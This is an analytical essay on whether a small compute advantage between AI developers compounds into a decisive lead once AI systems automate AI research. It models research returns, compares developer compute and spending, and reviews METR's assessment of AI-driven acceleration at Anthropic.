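# Whether small compute leads compound once AI systems automate AI research

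## How AI developers turn computing power into research

Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic develop AI models on very large numbers of specialised chips. They use the chips' processing power, known as compute, to train models, run them for customers, and do the research that improves the next model. Until recently, human staff did nearly all of that research. AI systems now do a growing share of it, and the leading developers want them to do most of the rest.

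If two developers have equally good models and methods but one has 20% more compute, that developer might stay only slightly ahead once AI systems take over their research. Or its lead might keep growing until the other developer can't catch up, because its AI researchers would find improvements a little sooner, and those improvements would help them find the next ones sooner still. Informed people disagree about which outcome to expect.

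The example is close to the real situation. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates developers' compute at the end of 2025 in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. OpenAI had about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. By these middle estimates, OpenAI had 10% more compute than DeepMind, and Anthropic had 20% more than Meta, but the estimates are too uncertain to confirm either lead (DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million). Gaps of this size also open and close quickly. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, and a developer growing at that pace adds 20% in about seven weeks.

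### What the chips do

Training a model means adjusting it through weeks or months of calculation until it performs well. Before the final training run for a released model, the developer tests ideas at small scale to see whether they work and at larger scale to see whether they keep working, generates artificial training data, and trains whole models that it never releases. The computing power used for this preparatory work is called experiment compute. Running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a customer's question, takes inference compute. The newest use of inference compute is AI research itself, with the developer running its own models to write code, start experiments and read the results.

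AI developers can reassign chips fairly easily, at least within research. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its strongest model line at the time, to more secure computing environments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the number of chips assigned to Astra in the analysed workloads fell by 59% within a week, and about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models.

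Developers rarely disclose how much compute goes to each use. The best-known estimate is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on compute for inference. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the size of the chip cluster by the length of the run and the rental price of a chip. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. For the other models, it estimated how many calculations the training took and converted that into a cost, using standard assumptions about chip utilization and hourly chip costs. All the final runs together cost roughly $500 million, so about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to something other than the runs that produced its released models.

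The estimate is rough because the spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, with the last quarter still a projection, and because Epoch had to guess over how many years the company was spreading part of its research bill. But Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, later used the stock-market prospectuses of two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and also found that final runs took a minority of the money. They caution against treating these shares of spending as shares of computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a big training run does and so get less computation per dollar.

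For later periods, Epoch AI has made a projection for OpenAI and reconstructed Anthropic's 2025 accounts from press reports. Another source for these periods is Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, which Downing (2026) summarises in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Developer and period | Compute for R&D | Compute for customers | Final runs' share of R&D compute | Source |
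|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $1.8bn | 9.6% | Epoch AI; Denain and Wu |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9bn (projected) | roughly as much as R&D | unknown | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | unknown | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of an $8.9bn total | under a third | unknown | Downing |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141m | $38m (nine months) | 22.6% | Denain and Wu; Epoch AI |
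| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216m | $9m (six months) | 12.3% | Denain and Wu; Epoch AI |

The split matters for whether leads compound, because only the compute a developer spends on research can lead to better methods. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 46% more compute than Anthropic, but it was spending roughly half of its compute budget on R&D, while Anthropic was spending about 60%. Applying those shares to the chip counts reduces OpenAI's lead in research compute to about 20%. (This mixes a year's spending with a year-end count of chips, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.) Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at 3x, compared with Anthropic's 4x. If both companies kept up those rates and their chip counts grew in line with spending, OpenAI's lead in total compute would be gone in about sixteen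 months.

The argument depends most on how much of the R&D budget goes to running models as researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the published figures for every input to AI research, but lists "No data available" for this one. The nearest thing to a measurement is in OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which says that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share isn't given, so the share could still be small even after that growth. Cunningham and colleagues assume that spending on running models as researchers remains low compared with spending on salaries and experiments.

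### Better methods count as extra compute

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) says that AI models improve, broadly, because developers use more compute or use it better. Using compute better includes nearly everything apart from the hardware, such as changes to the model's structure, the training procedure, the choice of data and the tools around the finished system.

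*Algorithmic efficiency* measures the second kind of progress as the amount of capability a developer gets from a unit of compute. Researchers estimate it by tracking how much compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance as methods improve. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI finding that the best image recognition programs in 2017 needed one eighteenth as much compute to run as programs of equal quality had needed in 2012. For language models, Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a system to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. The other estimates they collected for recent progress are mostly between 3x and 10x a year. This spread shows how hard efficiency is to measure when a model has many abilities instead of one score.

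A developer's *effective compute* is its physical compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the two developers in the opening example have 120 and 100 units of physical compute and start from the same methods, with an efficiency of 1. Their effective compute is then 120 and 100. If both triple their efficiency over the next year, the figures become 360 and 300, and the leader is still 20% ahead. If the leader's larger research effort instead raises its efficiency to 3.6 while the follower reaches 3, the figures become 432 and 300, and a 20% lead in physical compute has become a 44% lead in effective compute. If the follower reaches 3.6 and the leader only 3, the follower catches up, and both have 360.

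A good idea may help more at some scales than others, although the multiplication assumes that it helps equally at all of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and others that methods for the main phase of training improved by 1.5x a year for small models and 2.5x a year for the largest. If so, the developer with the most compute also gets the most out of each new idea.

Research has diminishing returns in two ways. Over time, researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Some kinds of improvement also have a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level code that drives a chip is already 50% efficient, the most anyone can still gain there is a factor of two. At any one moment, adding researchers also brings a less than proportional gain. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an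 intelligence explosion?* that researchers duplicate each other's efforts and have trouble dividing the most valuable work into parts. Farming, drug development and computer hardware have also needed more and more researchers to sustain steady progress. For our two developers, this means that the leader benefits less than proportionally from its additional researchers, and that it is already working on harder problems while the follower still has easier ones left.

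### When the researchers are software

Until now, AI developers doing research have had to spend money on compute to run experiments and on staff. The companies that publish both figures already spend more on compute. According to Epoch AI's reading of its accounts, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. But developers get chips and researchers from separate markets. If our two developers employ a thousand researchers each, 20% more chips lets the first run more experiments per researcher but doesn't give it more researchers. The second can make up for having fewer chips by hiring better people.

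Once AI systems do the research, a developer can use compute to run both researchers and experiments. A developer with 20% more chips can run 20% more of each, or any other mixture, without recruiting anyone. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes copies of an automated researcher running in parallel, around the clock, for as long as there is compute for them. A developer with less compute loses most of its chance to compensate by hiring, since the quality of its researchers now depends largely on the quality of its model. Some of this is already visible. By August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day.

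Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that the compute of a single leading developer today could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas the companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's models, which nobody has built yet.

Once AI systems automate research, developers must also divide their chips between running AI researchers and running experiments, and even millions of researchers would be of little use without experiments to test their ideas. A method that halves the compute needed to run a model still makes the product cheaper, but it now also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can support, and those researchers can look for the next such method. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that at full automation, even the current pace of efficiency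 gains would multiply the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

### Two expectations

On one view, a small lead becomes impossible to overcome once AI systems take over AI research. The leading developer has slightly better AI researchers, which build better successors, so its lead keeps growing. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, make a related point about states. They suggest that a country could use such an acceleration to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, though they don't forecast that this will happen. Anthropic seems to see its own market in similar terms. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's listing documents to mean that its core plan is to have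 AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. In the most extreme version of this view, the leader gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate the world.

Three arguments support the other view, that developers stay close to one another. The first concerns the supply of compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies, SpaceX rents out capacity to both Anthropic and Google, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that shortages of power and capital may slow the growth of compute for everyone. The second concerns the research itself. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, and Anson Ho have written about how a lack of compute for experiments could hold automated researchers back. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback from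 better AI to faster research is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger. The third concerns copying. Denain and Wu observe that if nine tenths of research compute goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. Epoch AI has found that the best freely downloadable models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, and infers that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage if it stopped improving its models.

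## What it means for a lead to compound

The strongest claim about compounding leads is that the first developer to automate AI research wins the whole contest, even if it is barely ahead at the time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) attributes this claim to what it calls the dominance doctrine. According to the doctrine, AI research will at some point stop depending on human experts, and its pace will depend only on how good the best AI systems are at research. If chips or energy run short, AI systems will help with that too, perhaps by designing faster chips. Progress will then compound exponentially and the gap between the leader and the rest will widen faster and faster, so even a small initial lead will become insurmountable.

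Most of the people Amadori and colleagues cite for this view make weaker claims. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote only that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of mere months could plausibly be decisive, but only if a rapid intelligence explosion occurs. Anthropic made the most categorical prediction in a pitch deck that the news site TechCrunch reported on. It wrote that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards.

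Anthropic still makes a version of the argument, now about countries, in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China. The paper argues that a developer with more compute can run more experiments and so find more improvements, and that this effect gets stronger as AI models do more of the research. It concludes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" and from there into a durable lead. But the advantage it considers is much larger than 20%. It cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls.

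The doctrine's strong claim has a problem, because exponential growth doesn't widen a gap in proportional terms. If two developers both double their capabilities every six months, and one starts 20% ahead, it is still 20% ahead after ten years. The absolute difference has grown a million-fold, but so have both developers' capabilities. The leader pulls away proportionally only if it grows faster than the follower, and proponents of the claim need to explain why it would.

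### Three measures of a lead

One developer can be ahead of another in at least three senses. The *compute edge* is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, which is 1.2 in the opening example. The *time lead* is the number of months between the leader reaching a capability and the follower reaching it. The *capability gap* is the difference between their capabilities on the same date, which the calculations below express as a ratio of algorithmic efficiency or of effective compute.

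The time lead and the capability gap can move in opposite directions. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and the follower is three months behind, the leader's efficiency is 32% higher than the follower's. If progress then becomes ten times as fast and the follower cuts its delay to one month, the time lead shrinks by two thirds. But the leader's efficiency is now 150% higher, because one month brings as much progress as ten months did before.

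Which measure matters depends on what the follower needs. If it only wants to reach a certain capability, such as a model that can find flaws in the follower's software, what matters is how many months behind it is. The capability gap at a given time matters if the follower has to compete with the leader's models, or defend itself against them, on the day they come out. Anthropic uses the measure in months when it sets a goal of 12 to 24 months for the American lead.

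A developer can also lead in areas other than its models. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes temporary first-mover gains from self-reinforcing advantages. The author's summary, which has the same title, compares a leader and a follower on AI capabilities, use of AI across the economy, and compute infrastructure. A more efficient training method, like those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can close the gap in capabilities without closing the other two.

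A lead compounds if being ahead makes the leader improve at a faster proportional rate than the follower, so the capability gap widens even if the leader gains no new advantage from outside.

### The research equation

Economists who model AI research mostly start from an equation that Charles Jones used in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives it in a form that, leaving out a constant, comes to this:

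dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. *R* is research effort at that moment.

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much progress speeds up when a developer adds more research effort in parallel. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the speed. λ is below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.5, doubling the effort raises the speed by only 41%.

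The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, R^λ divided by A^β. With β = 1, a developer that has doubled its efficiency needs to double R^λ to keep growing at the same percentage rate. With a smaller β, improvements get harder to find more slowly.

The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, is called the *returns to research*. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 2, doubling that effort makes the methods four times as efficient, and at r = 0.5 it makes them 1.4 times as efficient.

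When people do a company's research, *R* depends on the number of researchers, which better methods don't increase. For full automation, Chan, Winter and colleagues assume that research effort grows in proportion to *A*, because more efficient models let the same chips run more automated researchers. They also assume that the effective number of researchers rises by the same proportion when a method makes a model smarter instead of more efficient, but they call this assumption potentially questionable.

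Tadepalli has a more basic objection to measuring all research effort on one scale. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates which research tasks AI systems can do at all from how much work they do per unit of compute. In that model, progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough. The simpler equation can still show how a lead changes over time, but it probably understates the follower's disadvantage if its models can't do some research tasks that the leader's can.

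### How far behind the follower falls

Let compute supply all the research, so that effort is efficiency times compute, or R = A·C. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Now take two developers who start with the same methods and never change their stock of compute. The follower has 1 unit and the leader has *k* units. (The calculations from here on are illustrations with round numbers, and aren't forecasts.)

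At any given level of efficiency, the two developers' rates of progress differ only in the factor C^λ, so the leader improves k^λ times as fast. The follower therefore takes k^λ times as long to reach any level. This ratio doesn't depend on the returns to research, r. They determine whether progress speeds up or slows down as efficiency rises, but they do so equally for both developers.

With k = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, the factor is the square root of 1.2, or about 1.095, so the follower needs about 9.5% longer than the leader to reach the same level of efficiency. If the leader takes 12 months, the follower takes about 13.1, and if the leader takes 24 months, the follower takes about 26.3. The time lead grows, but only in proportion to the time the leader takes, so it shrinks if automation shortens that time. If the leader takes four months, the follower arrives less than two weeks later.

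That is far from insurmountable, although the result depends a lot on λ. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from Forethought, a group that researches the transition to advanced AI, uses a λ of 0.6. With that value, the 12-month climb takes the follower 13.4 months. With no duplication (λ = 1), it takes 14.4 months. Chan, Winter and colleagues average the central estimates from three areas of AI research and get a λ of 1.40, which would mean 15.5 months. A λ above 1 is odd, since it implies that doubling the effort more than doubles the speed, and Tadepalli's model rules it out. The 1.40 figure also comes from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips.

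If the leader has 11 times as much compute as the follower and λ = 0.5, the follower needs almost 40 months to make the progress the leader makes in 12. If China's developers copied nothing, the United States would have a larger lead than Anthropic hopes for, even at this conservative value of λ.

These delays are only for matching the leader's algorithmic efficiency. To match the leader's *effective compute*, the follower also has to make up for having fewer chips, so it needs an efficiency 20% above the leader's. That takes about two more months if efficiency is tripling every year. This extra delay gets shorter when progress speeds up, and it isn't part of the compounding because it is there from the first day.

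### How wide the capability gap gets

The gap on a given date depends heavily on the returns to research, r. Suppose λ = 0.5. If r = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 41% longer than the one before, so progress keeps slowing. If r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the one before, so progress accelerates by itself.

When progress keeps slowing, the leader's relative lead has a limit, because the leader reaches the harder problems first. For any r below 1, efficiency eventually grows in proportion to (C^λ · t)^(1/(β−λ)), where *t* is time. Dividing the leader's efficiency by the follower's cancels the time and leaves k^(λ/(β−λ)), or k^(r/(1−r)). For a 20% compute edge, this limit is 1.2 at r = 0.5 and about 5.2 at r = 0.9. At r = 1 or above, the ratio in the equation grows without limit.

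The limits can be misleading, however, because the developers may have to make an enormous amount of progress to get near them. The table gives the ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's at two points along the way, again with k = 1.2 and λ = 0.5.

| Returns to research (r) | Ratio once the follower's efficiency has risen 10-fold | Ratio once it has risen 1,000-fold | Eventual ratio |
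|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.9 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 1.28 | 2.5 | no limit |

Multiplying each ratio by 1.2 gives the gap in effective compute. A thousand-fold improvement would take about three years if efficiency grew 10-fold a year, or about six if it grew 3-fold. Over that much improvement, it makes little difference whether r is 0.9 or 1. People argue about whether r is above or below 1 because that determines whether progress can accelerate on its own, but it matters less for the size of a lead over the next few years. At r = 1.2, a developer with 20% more chips ends up with methods two and a half times as efficient as its rival's, which is a large advantage but far from enough to dominate the world.

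In practice, the ratio between leader and follower can't keep growing forever either. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI progress will run into computational and physical limits. Forethought's model therefore lowers r a little with every doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling, where software can't improve any further. In a two-developer version, the leader would reach the ceiling first, and the gap in effective compute would shrink back to the original 20% once the follower got there too. Even before the ceiling, runaway growth may be harder to get than these equations imply. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows that growth can be faster than exponential without heading to infinity at a fixed date. Ord also stresses that each loop from better AI to better research takes time,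 which the equation here treats as zero.

A short delay can also leave the follower's models far behind the leader's. In the same 12-month climb, the follower finishes 1.1 months late. If the leader compressed three years of ordinary progress into those 12 months and keeps up that average pace, then while the follower finishes, the leader makes as much progress as would ordinarily take about 3.4 months. If it compressed ten years into the 12 months, the figure is about 11.5 months. Forethought thinks the first speed is likelier than not and the second is possible but unlikely.

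### A head start with equal compute

The dominance doctrine is about who crosses the threshold first, and a developer can do that without having more chips. Suppose two developers have the same compute and follow the same path, but one started three months earlier. The follower then reaches every level exactly three months after the leader, however fast or slow progress becomes, so the lead does not compound when measured in time.

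The capability gap widens as progress speeds up, because it equals the progress the leader makes in three months. If that gap starts at 32%, as in the earlier example, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's would rise to 2.3 if the pace tripled and to almost 16 if it increased tenfold. The gap narrows when progress slows again, which begins soon after research becomes fully automatic if r is below 1, but only once the returns fall if r is above 1.

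A head start and a compute edge add up. If the leader starts three months early and also has 20% more compute, the follower finishes the 12-month climb 4.1 months behind.

The best-known argument that leads widen under accelerating growth comes from economics, and it is also a head-start argument. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, starts from the fact that countries have recently grown exponentially. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and if both grow at the same rate, that ratio will stay the same. But once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, and so on. Growth could then become faster than exponential, with bigger economies growing at higher rates.

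Davidson illustrates this with hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. An economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches Y₀/(1 − cY₀t) after *t* years, where *c* is a constant. (Davidson calls it *k*, but here *k* is the compute edge.) If two economies start at 120 and 100 and *c* is 0.001, they initially grow at 12% and 10% a year. After five years they reach 300 and 200, so the larger economy's lead has grown from 20% to 50%. After eight years they reach 3,000 and 500, and the larger economy is six times the size of the other.

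The time lead hasn't changed, though. The smaller economy needs one year and eight months to grow from 100 to 120, and from then on it repeats the larger one's history with exactly that delay. It reaches 300 after six years and eight months, and 3,000 after nine years and eight months. One person can therefore look at such a model and conclude that the leader is pulling away, because the gap in size keeps growing, while another concludes that the rival is only ever twenty months behind.

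Davidson doesn't think the basic argument is enough by itself. Countries trade, so their growth depends on the size of their trading bloc, and a country with a quarter of world output can't outgrow a bloc of everyone else. It would need more than half. (AI developers could in principle pool their compute in the same way. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had about 60% more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, though they are rivals and show no sign of doing this.) Davidson is most convinced by the objection that laggards can copy the leader's technology. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

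Davidson also considers how a single company's head start could grow, which the simple model leaves out. The first company to automate AI research gets a burst of progress. Its demonstrations then attract more investment than its rivals' do, and it can make better use of chips, so it might buy most of the world's AI compute before they catch up. The chip purchases matter most for compounding, because they turn a head start that would otherwise stay at three months into a compute edge, which makes the time lead grow. Davidson thinks it unlikely that a company would go on to outgrow the world economy, but more plausible than one might expect.

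### Why automation gives compute more weight

While people do the research, compute is one of two inputs, alongside labour. Suppose research effort is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which is close to the even split that Forethought assumes. If two developers have staffs of equal size and quality, 20% more compute gives the leader just over 8.5% more research effort. Once compute supplies the labour as well, its exponent becomes 0.55 + 0.45 = 1, so 20% more compute gives the leader 20% more research effort.

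With λ = 0.5, the follower's delay on a 12-month climb grows from half a month before automation to 1.1 months after it. Before automation, the follower could have cancelled the leader's edge by hiring 16% more researchers of the same quality.

Automation also removes a limit on the capability gap. When people do the research, more efficient methods don't add researchers, so the ratio of the two developers' efficiency settles at the ratio of their research effort raised to the power r. At r = 1, the 20% compute edge would give the leader a permanent efficiency advantage of less than 9%. With automated researchers and the same r, the ratio has no limit. The lead therefore compounds because better methods increase research effort. Without that feedback, extra compute produces only a modest, stable lead.

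The feedback may be weaker than R = A·C implies, because better methods might not reduce the compute that experiments need. In Forethought's model, better software increases research labour, but compute for experiments stays constant. If the leader has 20% more compute for both labour and experiments, the follower still takes k^λ times as long to reach any level. But the returns to research that determine whether the gap has a limit are lower, because efficiency raises only the labour part of the research effort. If labour and experiments have equal weights, these returns are half as high. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a more severe possibility, that labour and compute hardly substitute for each other. Self-improvement would then stall for lack of experiments.

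### What the two-developer model takes for granted

Besides full automation, the calculations rest on three assumptions that real developers could easily break.

The leader in compute may start with worse methods than a follower. At r = 1 and λ = 0.5, a follower that starts with 10% better methods stays ahead in efficiency until its own has risen about 2.7-fold, when the faster-growing leader overtakes it. With r below 1, the starting point also matters less over time. With r above 1, a better start can matter more than a small compute edge, because whoever is further along also accelerates sooner.

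This comparison assumes that each developer's compute stays constant throughout the climb. In reality, a 20% edge can appear or vanish within weeks. If the edge changes hands halfway through the climb, the two developers finish about level. For a lead to compound as described here, the leader has to keep its edge throughout the climb, or its better models have to help it get more chips.

**No copying.** The follower discovers everything for itself. If it could instead learn each of the leader's methods one month after the leader found it, it would never be more than a month behind in algorithmic efficiency, however large the leader's compute advantage. Parker Whitfill, who has also worked on the compute bottleneck, thinks it is not obvious that recursive self-improvement would lock in a lead. Whitfill notes that a developer could try to prevent copying by keeping its best models for internal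 use, but would then give up some of the revenue that pays for its chips.

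## The point at which AI takes over AI research, and how near it is

The calculations for two developers assume full automation, which no developer has reached. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. But AI systems do more and more of the other research work, and progress at Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled in speed within a year. The effects of a compute lead could therefore start to change before anyone would call AI research automated.

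When assessing compute leads, the research-automation threshold is the point at which AI systems do most of the work in AI research, so that how much research a developer does depends more on its chips than on its staff. A practical test is whether a developer with fewer chips could still keep up by hiring better people. Counting hours worked is a worse test, because OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) already run for more hours than its researchers work, yet most of the research would presumably stop if the people left.

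### Where different people draw the line

The least demanding version is AI that speeds up human researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines this speedup as "serial labour acceleration". The acceleration is 4x if a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having its technical staff work four times as fast without them. Even a 4x acceleration doesn't make AI progress four times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for their experiments.

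Output figures are an even less direct measure of research progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI coding tools took off, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that an eightfold increase in code would still imply that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this conclusion.

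Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold based on the pace of AI progress, and Cotra (2026) summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's contribution caused this, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. A company could meet both conditions while people still made every important decision.

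OpenAI defines its "research intern" milestone as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own measurements, OpenAI reached that milestone in September 2026. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would still work under human supervision.

Full automation goes further, with AI doing every part of the research, including deciding what to work on. Even that doesn't guarantee runaway progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes full automation from an intelligence explosion, which requires better AI to speed up research enough to keep progress accelerating with a fixed stock of compute. In the research equation, this means the returns to research must be above 1.

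People often confuse these versions, which can lead them to miss a risk. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a substantial acceleration before full automation. By the autumn, METR believed it was seeing such an acceleration.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

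Anthropic invited METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, to review internal data and interview staff while the company was preparing its stock-market listing (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR published the results on November 5, 2026, and *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists the main figures.

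The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark results, training compute, headcount and the use of AI inside the company. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the benchmark data covered unreleased models as well as released ones, but that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

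METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 using other reasonable ways of analysing the data, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

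All of these estimates are above 1, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that it doubled. The shape of the speed-up is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, and an unchanged pace otherwise. The unreleased models in METR's graph make that view hard to maintain, but they don't rule out a jump combined with a faster pace. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace also fitted quite well. Automation should produce a lasting rise in pace, so a jump from one unusually large model would be little evidence of it.

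METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. This attribution is the weakest part of the public case, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half after allowing for growth in research compute. AI progress has also sped up before without automated research to explain it. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures that seems to date from 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and this limit also applies to METR's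 estimate.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This matters for whether a lead can compound, because a shortage of experiment compute is the most common reason to think it can't. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks as well, so outsiders can't see which ones METR considered or how close any of them might be.

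According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR published a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors, so Anthropic at least believes that rivals could gain from learning how its research works.

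Estimates of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research are too close to the company's own line, and too uncertain, to show whether it has crossed it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version put the effect of AI on research at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it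 "may imminently meet" the line for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

### What OpenAI has counted

OpenAI published two sets of internal measurements in the autumn of 2026. Both cover its researchers' use of agents in far more detail than anything Anthropic has released, but neither gives outsiders a comparable estimate of how much the agents are speeding up AI progress.

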